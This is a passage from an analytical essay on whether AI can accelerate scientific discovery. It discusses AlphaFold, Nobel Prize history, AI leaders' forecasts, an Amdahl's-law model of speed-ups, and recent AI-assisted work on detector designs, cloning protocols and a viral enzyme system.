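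A neural network then builds up two tables, one for the lined-up sequences and one with an entry for every pair of amino acids. It refines them over 48 rounds, passing information between the two. Part of this work compares amino acids in threes, since the distances between any three points must satisfy

*d*(A, C) ≤ *d*(A, B) + *d*(B, C)

The last part of the network uses the tables to move and turn each amino acid into place. It outputs a position for every atom except hydrogen, and a score from 0 to 100 for how reliable each part of the prediction is likely to be.

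The main evidence that this works comes from CASP, a contest held every two years. Its organisers collect protein structures that researchers have measured but not yet published, and competitors receive only the sequences. The usual score is

GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

where *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 Å of their measured position, *P*₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. A prediction with percentages of 80, 92, 98 and 100 would score 92.5. In the fourteenth contest, CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold2 had a median score of 92.4, and 87 for the hardest group of proteins. Scores around 90 are roughly as good as an experiment. The typical error along the protein's backbone was about 1 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method.

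The first version of AlphaFold had scored just under 60 on the hardest proteins two years earlier, with much the same data available. Most of the gain between the two contests must therefore have come from a better design, so DeepMind's reasoning contributed a great deal.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on about 170,000 measured structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that began in 1971 with seven. Researchers had measured most of the archive's structures with X-ray crystallography, and most of the rest with nuclear magnetic resonance or electron microscopy. The archive's American branch has estimated that replacing one structure would cost about $100,000 on average. At that rate, replacing the training set would cost about $17 billion. AlphaFold2 also depends on decades of DNA sequencing, and its accuracy drops sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences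 available.

AlphaFold needed no new measuring instrument, but it could hardly have been developed much earlier. When CASP began in 1994, the archive held only a few thousand protein structures, and the fast chips DeepMind used to train the network did not exist.

### Why the record may understate what old data can give

Scientists could probably have made more discoveries from existing data, because few people search it. Researchers usually build careers on their own measurements, and until recently many older results existed only on paper or photographic plates. Few fields have an archive like the Protein Data Bank, which holds so many results in a standard form.

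Scientists missed a chance to find evidence of the faint microwaves left over from the early universe. In 1941 Andrew McKellar worked out from starlight that certain molecules in space had a temperature of about 2.3 degrees above absolute zero. In 1948 Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman predicted that radiation from the early universe should have cooled to about 5 degrees. Anyone who knew both results could have suspected that this radiation was warming the molecules, though confirming it would have taken a direct measurement. Apparently nobody made the connection until after Penzias and Wilson detected the radiation by accident in the 1960s.

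Relevant theories can go unused too. James Bjorken predicted in 1967 how electrons should scatter off protons if protons contain smaller particles. According to Schindler, experimenters at Stanford found this pattern unexpectedly the next year and then asked Bjorken to help them interpret it. The experimenters won the 1990 prize, but Bjorken never won one.

Lise Meitner helped discover nuclear fission by interpreting existing data. In December 1938 Otto Hahn wrote to her that he and Fritz Strassmann had found barium after bombarding uranium with neutrons. She and her nephew Otto Frisch realised that the uranium nucleus had split. They calculated that the fragments would together be lighter than the original nucleus by about a fifth of a proton's mass, equivalent to about 200 million electronvolts by *E* = *mc*². This matched the energy they expected the two fragments to gain by repelling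 each other. Hahn alone received the 1944 chemistry prize, so a count of prizes includes the experiment but not Meitner and Frisch's explanation of it.

Committees also wait for a theory to be confirmed, and the theorist may die before then. In Schindler's what-that discoveries, the prize came a median of 7 years after the observation but 52 years after the theory. Penrose was 89 when he won, Higgs 84 and Englert 80. Brout had died in 2011, and the Academy does not give prizes to the dead. The wait between the work and the prize has also grown for laureates in general, from 10 years in the 1920s to about 25 in the 2000s, according to studies cited in *From North American hegemony to global competition for scientific leadership*.

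Hassabis and Jumper received their Nobel Prize only four years after CASP14, the 2020 protein structure prediction contest. Experimenters had already measured the structures used in the contest, so the predictions could be confirmed almost immediately.

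## What does the record imply for forecasts of discovery by AI?

Few Nobel prizes went to discoveries made by reasoning alone. Most published forecasts of discovery by AI involve AI doing more than reasoning, so this record is weaker evidence against AI making many discoveries than it may appear.

### Amodei on tools in biology

The most detailed forecast is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and runs as millions of copies. It has no body, but it can order materials, tell people which experiments to run and control laboratory equipment through a computer. He predicts that within 5 to 10 years of such an AI being built, biology and medicine could make the progress that would otherwise take 50 to 100 years.

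Amodei's argument depends heavily on tools. He thinks biology gets about one major discovery a year, often a broad technique for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. His examples include CRISPR, microscopy, DNA sequencing and optogenetics, and in a note he quotes the shortened version of Brenner's remark, which puts techniques first. Some of his other examples are not tools in the sense used here, since mRNA vaccines are a product and germ theory is an idea. Still, he and Krauss broadly agree about what moves science forward. Amodei is optimistic because he thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often with many more talented researchers.

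Amodei points out that a tiny number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that talent makes a large difference. Frederick Sanger, for example, won two chemistry prizes, and both depended on methods he had developed for reading the sequences of proteins and DNA. But a successful laboratory also attracts money and good students, so talent is only part of the explanation. Amodei adds that successful projects often started out small and unpromising. Krauss's figures for early prototypes are consistent with this, though he chose tools in a way that favoured cheap ones.

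Amodei also thinks that many of these discoveries could have come years earlier. His main example, CRISPR, is weak, and PCR would have been a better one. He writes that biologists had known of CRISPR since the 1980s and took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. But researchers spent most of those years finding out what the system did and which parts it needed. Smarter researchers could probably have saved some of that time, but a missing idea doesn't explain the whole delay.

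Amodei thinks there are limits to what intelligence can do. He borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, which is how much one more unit of something adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Similarly, more intelligence may add little if cells grow at a fixed speed, data are missing, a system is chaotic, or laws and customs restrict what can be done. He notes that particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

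He predicts a tenfold speed-up and not a hundredfold one because of these limits. Running experiments and developing hardware take time, and researchers have to do both repeatedly to learn things that nobody could deduce. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, through many projects running at once, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year.

Amodei's later essays keep the medical forecast but ask for slower AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His 2024 forecast had counted from the arrival of powerful AI rather than from the present. He also argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026)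 proposed legal speed limits to prevent that process from running entirely by itself.

### Forecasts from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive wanted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal, by its own measurements, and gave March 2028 as the date for the second.

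The automated researcher is meant to work on deep learning and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), where experiments run on computers. Reaching that goal would not show that AI can make discoveries in biology or physics. Even in this field, people at OpenAI still set the priorities, and they had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

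Sam Altman's own forecasts are broader and vaguer. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he raised the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month, referring mainly to AI research. That October he expected OpenAI's systems to make small discoveries in 2026 and perhaps big ones in 2028, according to Mesazhi's *Më 2026 presim që AI të bëjë zbulime të vogla*. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that in December 2026 he said the company's next models would help people build new things and "discover new science". In these forecasts, he says little about where new measurements would come from.

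Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI's science team, says in The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering* that GPT-5.2 has read nearly every paper of the last 30 years and can bring in analogies from unrelated fields. He adds that speeding up science does not require Einstein-level ideas. The work he describes is mostly reasoning over what people have already published. In February 2026 he talked about fitting the next 25 years of science into five "if we can truly accelerate science" (Buntz (2026), *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5*).

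Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind makes the largest claims. In 2025 he said that human-level AI would let people colonise the galaxy "beginning in 2030" (Wilkins's *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (2025)). By February 2026 he was predicting a golden age of discovery within 10 to 15 years. He wants to move drug discovery from the laboratory to computer simulation, which he thinks could make it 1,000 times more efficient (ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Demis Hassabis για Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026)).

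Hassabis comes closest to describing discovery as pure computation, and his company Isomorphic Labs is testing the idea by designing drugs with successors of AlphaFold. Salkunrakentaja's *DeepMindin johtaja ennustaa* (2026) reports that the company postponed the planned start of its first clinical trials from 2025 to the end of 2026. WATTBA's *Nobelprijswinnaar Hassabis wil met AI alle ziektes uitbannen* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 the company had just raised $5 billion but had still not tested a drug in people.

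None of these forecasts describes discovery as reasoning alone. *Tool Use and "AI Scientists"* (2026) describes a view closer to that, in which AI will somehow reason from first principles without conventional simulation tools, but notes that people rarely state it explicitly and that it comes up mostly in conversation.

### The argument from tools

A sceptic can still use the history of science to argue that AI will disappoint:

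1. Most breakthroughs needed new tools.
2. AI mainly speeds up reasoning.
3. Making tools is mostly not reasoning.
4. So AI can speed up breakthroughs only to a limited extent.

The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* similarly argues that major discoveries more often come with a new view of nature than with better analysis of existing data, though it accepts that AI is exceptionally good at finding patterns in data.

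### Were the breakthroughs waiting for tools?

Greenwald's coding suggests that roughly 58% to 82% of prizes involved a new method, so it is probably right that most prizes needed one, if "needed" only means that the laureates used it. But the argument about AI holds only if the lack of a tool held the discovery back, as it probably did for gravitational waves. If the tool had already been available for twenty years, better reasoning might have led to the finding sooner. Nobody has counted how many prizes fit each pattern.

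The prizes also record what people managed to find, and people have rarely searched old results thoroughly. AI models have already found some forgotten answers. In October 2025, Weil and others at OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had solved several open problems in mathematics, but mathematicians pointed out that it had found the solutions in old papers. This embarrassed the company, though Weil later argued that recovering forgotten answers also speeds up research. McKellar's temperature for molecules in space supports his argument, since no one connected it to the early universe for more than twenty years.

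One can even argue for optimism from Krauss's findings, because AI fits his broad definition of a tool, which includes aids to thinking. LSE Impact's *From microscopes to AI?*, a post that draws on the study of major discoveries, puts AI next to the microscope in its title. The Economist's *How artificial intelligence can revolutionise science* argued in 2023 that hopes for AI have a solid historical basis, because new tools led to earlier bursts of discovery. Cosmos Institute's *Science Needs Scientists* stresses that AI tools are accessible, which lets researchers in one field use advances from another.

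A tool for thinking can be productive. Modern statistics is one of the ten tools that Krauss found behind at least four later prizes each. But Fisher developed his statistical methods partly to plan field trials, which still required growing crops. The comparison with statistics supports the view that AI will contribute to many discoveries, but it doesn't show that discoveries will come ten times as fast.

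### Does AI speed up only reasoning?

So far the most dramatic results have come in mathematics, where reasoning alone can produce a proof. TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz* reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 400 problems in the autumn of 2026. The company also claimed to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain computing problems must take to solve, but nobody had independently verified that result. Laboratories do not seem to have produced anything on this scale with AI.

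AI's best-known results so far have mostly come from analysing data, but it would be a mistake to assume that AI will stay limited to this. Amodei describes a virtual biologist that plans experiments, has people or robots carry them out and invents new ways of measuring, and he complains that people usually mistake it for a program for analysing data. Google DeepMind planned to open an automated laboratory in Britain in 2026, with robots that make and test hundreds of materials a day, according to Buntz.

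Directing an experiment is different from shortening it, though. An AI that runs a mouse study still has to wait for the mice.

### How much of toolmaking is reasoning?

A good deal of the work of developing new instruments is theoretical or computational. Frank's contribution to cryo-electron microscopy was mathematics and software, Hell started from a calculation, and Weiss worked out most of LIGO's sources of noise on paper in 1972. *Why AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools* (*Nature*, 2026) suggests that helping to design instruments might be AI's most important contribution to science.

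So the third premise is false if it means that inventing a tool takes little thought. But faster thinking can shorten only the time spent thinking, which may have been a small part of the total. Hell's group demonstrated STED six years after he and Wichmann published the theory. LIGO took 43 years, part of which was spent persuading people to fund it. There is no record of how many of those years faster thinking could have saved.

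Besides reasoning and building, a project can spend much of its time waiting for money. Blekhman says in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that getting a grant funded takes 12 to 18 months. He thinks AI is useful for searching the literature and proposing hypotheses, but that these were never the slowest steps in most biomedical research programmes.

### The speed-up formula

Suppose a project used to take one unit of time. The physical share *f* of that time went on building, measuring or waiting, and the rest, 1 − *f*, went on thinking. If AI makes the thinking *k* times as fast, the project now takes *f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*, so

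overall speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from faster processors. With *k* = 100 and *f* = 0.5, the speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 2 times. With *f* = 0.1, it is 1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 9 times.

| Physical share *f* | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
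| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If physical work takes up a share *f* of a single project's time, faster thinking alone can speed the project up by a factor of at most 1/*f*. A tenfold speed-up therefore requires a physical share of 10% at most.

IceCube gives a rough idea of what *f* can be for a large instrument. The project took 23 years from Halzen's first proposal, and drilling alone took seven Antarctic summers spanning about six years, or about a quarter of the total. Instant thinking could therefore have made the project at most four times as fast, unless it also led to a quicker way to drill. Counting the earlier tests in the ice would lower that limit. For PCR, which needed only ordinary ingredients and short experiments, *f* was probably smaller, but nobody has measured it.

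The formula also suggests that slowing AI down a little would delay discoveries less than one might expect. If half of a medical project is physical work, an AI that speeds up the thinking 50 times makes the whole project 1.96 times as fast, and one that speeds it up 100 times makes it 1.98 times as fast. Amodei's plan to pace development would then delay cures mainly by postponing the first useful systems, and making later systems somewhat less capable would add hardly any delay.

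### Why the Nobel count is not the physical share

The share of prizes that went to tools can't be used as *f*, because *f* is a fraction of time and Krauss and Greenwald both counted prizes. With *k* = 100, using it would give meaningless speed-ups of about 3.5 from Krauss's 28% and 1.2 from Greenwald's 82%. PCR and LIGO count as one award each, although PCR took two years and LIGO took 43. The Higgs award counts as theory, yet physicists waited almost half a century for a machine that could find the particle.

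Even with a good estimate of *f* for every project, the average would mislead. Suppose 80% of discoveries come from projects with an *f* of 0.5 and 20% from projects with an *f* of 0.1, and all of them run side by side. With *k* = 100, the first group produces discoveries about 2 times as fast and the second about 9 times as fast. The total rate rises by a factor of

0.8 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 9.2 ≈ 3.4

Using the average *f* of 0.42 would have given only 2.3. More than half of all discoveries would now come from the group that used to supply a fifth. Something like this may already be happening in mathematics. AI could greatly increase the total number of discoveries while only slightly increasing the number that need a new instrument.

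### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has applied a similar idea to whole economies. When a result requires many different tasks, doing most of them extremely well cannot make up for doing one slowly. He calls the slow tasks weak links. If a project has four tasks that each take a quarter of the time, and AI does three of them 100 times as fast, the whole project gets only 3.9 times as fast, and the fourth task takes up 97% of the new total.

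OpenAI also expects that, as automation advances in its own laboratory, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. It says limited computing power may slow research too. The company ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than in any other month since January 2025, but it had also bought much more computing power, so the figures don't show how much AI contributed.

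Checking results is likely to be another constraint on discovery. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* calls validation the new bottleneck, and the mathematicians who have to read OpenAI's manuscripts would probably agree. Mathematicians can check a proof without a laboratory, but checking thousands of proposed drug targets would take thousands of experiments, so many more hypotheses could increase the physical share of the work.

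Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI could slow science down by making papers easier to produce, when a shortage of papers was never the problem. Blekhman is less pessimistic and compares AI with earlier information technology, which took more than a decade to affect productivity and required organisations to change how they worked. He expects science to follow the same path, or possibly a worse one.

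### More projects at once

The formula describes how long one project takes, but Amodei's tenfold figure is about how many discoveries arrive each year. These can change separately:

discoveries per year = projects under way / years per project

If 100 projects are under way and each takes ten years, ten finish every year. Suppose AI halves the time. To finish 100 a year instead of ten, scientists would then need 500 projects under way, with five times as much laboratory space, equipment and skilled help. Millions of AI copies could do the thinking for these projects but would not supply the equipment. A fivefold expansion is easy to imagine for cheap tools like PCR, but much harder for an instrument like LIGO.

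Running more projects in parallel doesn't speed up a chain of discoveries that each depend on the one before. Ten such discoveries that take ten years each will take a century, or 50 years if each is made twice as fast. Amodei thinks that many of biology's big discoveries, perhaps most, are independent. The tools in earlier sections suggest that dependence is common. Tiselius turned to electrophoresis because the ultracentrifuge disappointed him, Betzig needed a light-activated protein, and CRISPR needed DNA sequencing. But these chains were fairly short, so there may be room for a lot of parallel work. A decade of such work could produce as many discoveries as a normal century, but probably fewer that build on several earlier ones.

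### Fewer experiments and better simulations

Thinking can also reduce the physical share itself. Much of that share consists of repeated rounds of building and testing, and an AI that chose experiments better might need fewer of them. With *f* = 0.5 and *k* = 100, halving the number of rounds raises the speed-up from 2 to

1 / (0.25 + 0.005) ≈ 3.9

This is a much bigger gain than any further increase in *k* could give. Amodei mentions it only in a note, but it may be the best reply to the sceptics. For example, someone who had read everything about polar ice might have told Halzen's group to put its first sensors deeper. But nobody would have planned an experiment to look for a blinking fluorescent protein, since Moerner did not know such a thing existed.

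In medicine, better ideas could shorten the trials. Trials are slow partly because most new drugs work only slightly better than the old ones, as Amodei points out. For a given level of confidence, the number of patients needed depends on the size of the effect *δ* as

patients needed ∝ 1 / *δ*²

so a drug with three times the effect needs only a ninth as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. Some waiting will remain, because nobody can learn in one year whether a drug is safe to take for ten.

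Simulation can replace experiments when scientists know the relevant laws and have enough computing power to do the calculation. LIGO's physicists calculated what signal colliding black holes should produce long before they detected one. Simulation helps much less when the answer depends on something nobody has measured. The theory of the Higgs particle did not predict its mass, and theory wrongly ruled out freezing water into a glass.

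Hassabis's hopes for drugs lie somewhere in between, because AlphaFold learned from measured structures, but a patient's body is far more complicated than one protein. According to Salkunrakentaja, a new drug usually takes more than ten years and costs about $2.5 billion, and only about one in ten drugs that enter trials is approved. If a drug took four years to design and six to test, designing it 1,000 times as fast would only shorten the process from ten years to about six. Better designs could help more by raising the success rate. If two drugs in ten were approved, companies would need half as many trials for each new medicine.

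### Robots and software tools

Robotic laboratories also reduce the physical share, but only the handling part of it. A robot can work all night and prepare hundreds of samples at once, but the cells still divide at the same rate. Robots will probably help most in fields like materials chemistry, where researchers need to try many similar recipes and each test is quick.

Some tools are software, and for these the physical share can be very small. AlphaFold improved greatly in two years mainly because people at DeepMind thought of a better design, and an AI could plausibly have found that design much faster. According to Clubic's *Le mea culpa du Prix Nobel de l'IA*, Hassabis said in April 2026 that if it had been up to him, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold".

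AlphaFold was quick because other people had already filled the Protein Data Bank. A similar program to predict how drugs behave in the human body would need a similar archive, and somebody would first have to collect the data from patients.

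## Can AI systems invent instruments and techniques?

AI systems have designed instruments in simulation, improved a laboratory procedure and spotted an odd pattern in the DNA of viruses. There is no good example yet of an AI inventing a tool that many laboratories use. AlphaFold is widely used, but people invented it.

A new tool usually has to pass through four stages before it matters the way PCR did. Somebody proposes it, somebody calculates or simulates whether it should work, somebody builds it or tries it at the bench, and then other researchers find it useful. Some techniques skip simulation because nobody can accurately simulate a test tube full of enzymes.

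### Searching for a better gravitational-wave detector

In the most developed approach, a computer searches through possible designs. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, published in *Physical Review X* in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari looked for new ways to arrange the lasers, mirrors and beam splitters in a detector like LIGO.

One laser, four mirrors or beam splitters and two light detectors can be laid out in 3,000 ways, and ten optical elements in more than 100 million. Each element also has settings, such as how much light a mirror reflects, so nobody could try the layouts one at a time.

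A search of this kind has four parts:

- The simulator calculates how well a given design would work. Krenn and colleagues used Finesse, an existing program for simulating interferometers.
- The template describes a huge range of designs with a single list of numbers. Theirs is a grid of beam splitters with mirrors around each one. A mirror that lets all the light through might as well not be there, so changing the numbers can remove parts and turn one layout into another. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers.
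- The objective gives each design a score.
- The optimiser changes the numbers to improve the score.

For the objective, the simulator works out the weakest wave that a design could pick up at each frequency *f*:

*h*(*f*) = noise(*f*) / response(*f*)

The response is how strongly the detector's output changes when a wave of a given strain passes. A smaller *h* is better. The score depends on *h* at 100 frequencies and on penalties for designs that break practical limits, for example by putting too much light through one mirror.

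The simplest optimiser calculates how the score *L* changes with each number *x*, and takes a small step in the direction that lowers it:

new *x* = *x* − η × d*L*/d*x*

where η sets the size of the step. This can get stuck in a mediocre design that every small change makes worse. Krenn and colleagues therefore used a faster relative of this method and ran 1,000 searches at once, from a pool of thousands of starting designs. Their program mostly picks good designs from the pool, nudges them at random and improves them again. It also removes parts that make no difference. The whole search took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or roughly 170 years on a single processor.

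The scores did not improve steadily. They hardly moved for long periods and then jumped when the search hit on a new trick.

Krenn and colleagues compared the results with LIGO Voyager, physicists' design for a future detector. They first tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each kind of signal, so any remaining advantage had to come from the new layout. The table gives the largest improvement in sensitivity for each target.

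| Target | Frequencies | Gain over tuned Voyager | Gain over original Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of source | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times | 6.8 times |
| Black holes from the early universe | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times | 9.5 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times | 5.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star collisions | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times | 9.0 times |

The average gain can be much smaller than the largest one, at only 1.6 times for supernovae and 4.1 times for neutron stars. But a more sensitive detector covers far more space, so a gain of 4.1 times could mean nearly 70 times as many neutron-star signals. Krenn and colleagues report 50 layouts that beat the tuned Voyager, although their counts for the four targets add up to 59.

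### How far to trust a simulated design

The physicists then had to work out why the best designs were good. Most of the designs they examined send a separate laser into each arm, whereas LIGO splits one beam between the two. One such design responds to a gravitational wave just as LIGO does, and uses two 36-watt lasers where Voyager would need a single 152-watt laser.

Calling this program "AI" overstates what it is. It is an optimiser that people wrote, and it can use only the physics in Finesse. People also chose the template, the limits and the signals to look for. Still, it went well beyond tuning a known machine, because its layouts were new to specialists who had spent years on the problem.

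An optimiser will also exploit any gap between the simulation and the real world. When Krenn and colleagues scored designs at fewer than 100 frequencies, they often got "pathological" solutions, presumably designs that did well only at the scored frequencies. Their main comparison leaves out the noise from heat in the mirrors, which they analyse separately. LIGO's builders discovered many of their problems only by building prototypes, so a real version of one of these designs could easily fall short of its simulated gain.

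Nobody seems to have built any of these detectors. Krenn and colleagues report no prototype, and a full-size version could hardly be running yet, since LIGO took eight years to go from the start of construction to its first data. They think most of the layouts would fit LIGO's existing sites without extreme changes.

Physicists have built smaller designs found by computer search. Melvin, an earlier program of Krenn's, found a way to entangle three photons in a more complex state than anyone had managed before. In 2018 physicists in Vienna reported that they had built the setup and that it worked. This was a single experiment, not an instrument for other people to use, but it shows that a computer-generated layout can work when built.

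### Microscopes by the same method

*XLuminA* (2023) takes the same approach to light microscopes, to find designs nobody has thought of. The software calculates the slopes d*L*/d*x* automatically. Without this, an optimiser has to change each number slightly and rerun the simulation, which means 187 extra simulations per step for a design with 187 numbers. Calculating all the slopes automatically takes about as much computing as a few simulations.

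XLuminA rediscovered three known optical set-ups, including one based on STED, and proposed a new one that should resolve details smaller than Abbe's limit. The work, published in *Nature Communications* in 2024, was done entirely in simulation.

The rediscovery of STED is less impressive than it may sound, because a search can find STED only if the simulator includes stimulated emission, and anyone who adds that has already supplied much of Hell's idea. Betzig's method would have been even harder to find this way in 1995, because nobody could have simulated a blinking protein before Moerner found one.

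Search should therefore work best for instruments whose physics is completely known and whose parts can be combined in a great many ways. Interferometers fit that description, but most biological techniques do not.

### GPT-5 and a cloning protocol

Language models can draw on much more than one simulator. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment testing whether its model GPT-5 could improve molecular cloning, a standard way of copying a piece of DNA inside bacteria. OpenAI was testing its own product, and ran the experiment with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up.

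Biologists clone a piece of DNA in two main steps. They join it to a small ring of carrier DNA, then get the ring into bacteria, which copy it as they grow. A popular method for the first step, Gibson assembly, dates from 2009. Enzymes trim the DNA to leave matching single strands at its ends. These strands pair up, and other enzymes fill the gaps and seal the joins.

In each round GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations on a commercial version of Gibson assembly. Scientists carried them out, counted the colonies of bacteria and gave the model the best results. They answered its questions but offered no advice. They tried 44 reactions over five rounds. Each round took one or two days in the lab, so the five rounds needed at least five to ten days, however fast the model was.

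The best reaction added two proteins. One, gp32, comes from a virus and untangles loose strands of DNA. The other, RecA, comes from *E. coli* and helps each strand find its match. Together they gave 2.6 times as many correct clones as the standard method. Either protein alone gave fewer than the standard method, so a scientist who tested new ingredients one at a time would have rejected both.

The second step improved much more, and with a simpler change. GPT-5 suggested 13 changes in a single round. The best one gave a 36-fold gain. It was to spin the bacteria down in a centrifuge, pour off half the liquid and mix the bacteria back into the rest before adding the DNA. Biologists generally avoid such handling because they consider these cells fragile, but the cells tolerated it.

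If the two gains had multiplied fully, the total would have been 2.6 × 36, or about 94. The scientists measured 79.

That figure makes the result sound bigger than it is, because nearly all of the gain came from the centrifuge step, and other researchers had already reported something similar at an earlier stage of cell preparation. OpenAI says the gains are specific to its set-up and doesn't expect the new reaction to replace ordinary Gibson assembly for most purposes. In Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), Miles Wang of OpenAI called the result "a novel optimization gain". That description is fair, because GPT-5 improved an existing technique but did not invent one as important as PCR.

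The experiment also shows why proposals need careful testing. The scientists first measured each variation only once. The best of 44 noisy measurements is likely to be partly due to luck, and many of the gains shrank when the scientists retested the top eight reactions. The final figures come from three repeats, all within the same project.

### Robots at the bench

Red Queen Bio and another company, Robot on Rails, also tested whether a robot could do the work. A language model translated the written protocol into actions, a camera system located the equipment, and another program planned the robot's movements. The robot ran the standard method and GPT-5's best reaction from the first round. It measured a 2.13-fold improvement, compared with the 2.39-fold improvement measured by the human scientists.

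But with either method, the robot got only about a tenth as many colonies as people did. It would therefore be adequate for comparing two recipes but poor at making the large collections of clones that biologists want. OpenAI blames details such as how precisely the robot handled liquids and how well it controlled the temperature.

Anthropic opened a biology laboratory in 2026. One of the questions it is studying is whether AI can control laboratory robots with very little human involvement, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that human scientists were still doing all the experiments in September 2026.

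### A pattern in the DNA of viruses

CRISPR and the enzyme that made PCR convenient both came from microbes, so an AI might find the next such tool by searching existing DNA sequences. Anthropic claims in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) that its model Claude has found a candidate "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues asked Claude agents to find unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Their preprint from Anthropic's own team, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, reports that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours and searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. The agents found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked out 20 for a closer look.

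One agent noticed a row of repeating DNA units, each about 200 letters long, in large viruses that infect bacteria. The row was next to a gene for a reverse transcriptase and a gene for an unknown protein. Anthropic calls the combination ART.

Ordinary genome-search software sorts its results by features specified in advance, so it misses anything unusual that isn't on the list. Yoon and colleagues say that records of the agents' work show Claude reading the DNA itself and recognising that the repeats were unusual. If so, Claude did roughly what Ishino's group did when they came across the CRISPR repeats in 1987, but in a far larger dataset.

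Anthropic's scientists then found that the row of repeats is very active while the virus infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, and that it produces a set of separate short RNAs. CRISPR uses short RNAs as guides, so ART might be programmable too. But Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that nobody has shown that the enzyme uses these RNAs, or that ART can cut or edit anything.

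Amodei told the UN Security Council that the finding was preliminary but "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism". That is possible, but there is hardly any evidence for it yet. CRISPR took 25 years to go from the discovery of the first repeats to a gene editing tool. Biologists have better methods now, so ART should take less time if it turns out to be useful.

According to NDTV's *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System*, Anthropic acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and claims only that Claude was apparently the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein as parts of one system. Diario TI traces the enzyme to a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology*, which also described a neighbouring stretch of DNA that does not code for a protein.

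### Who found it first?

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed even the narrower claim. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports him saying that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched their work. He says he first found these enzymes in 2022 and that his group had identified the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The Insider adds that the group had used the same experimental data from 2022 that Anthropic says Claude found by itself. Mestre had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of papers about the enzymes to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on them.

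Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team has no access to those conversations. Mestre is switching from Claude to other companies' models anyway.

Both accounts could be true if Mestre's group found the system first without publishing it and Claude later found it independently. Anthropic would then lose its claim to priority, but the agents' work would still be good evidence that AI can spot such patterns. If Mestre's drafts did reach the training data, the evidence would be much weaker. The records of the agents' work cannot settle whether they did, because a model that had learned from the drafts might also start by reading the DNA and remarking on the repeats. Independent auditors could check the training data for Mestre's text, or someone could repeat the agents' search with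 a model whose training ended before he shared it.

Comparing four years with 21 hours is also misleading, because the 21 hours cover only the search, while Mestre's group had also been trying to understand the system.

Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*, one biologist wrote in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. The history of CRISPR supports this view. But Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" and worth further study, in remarks that Anthropic released.

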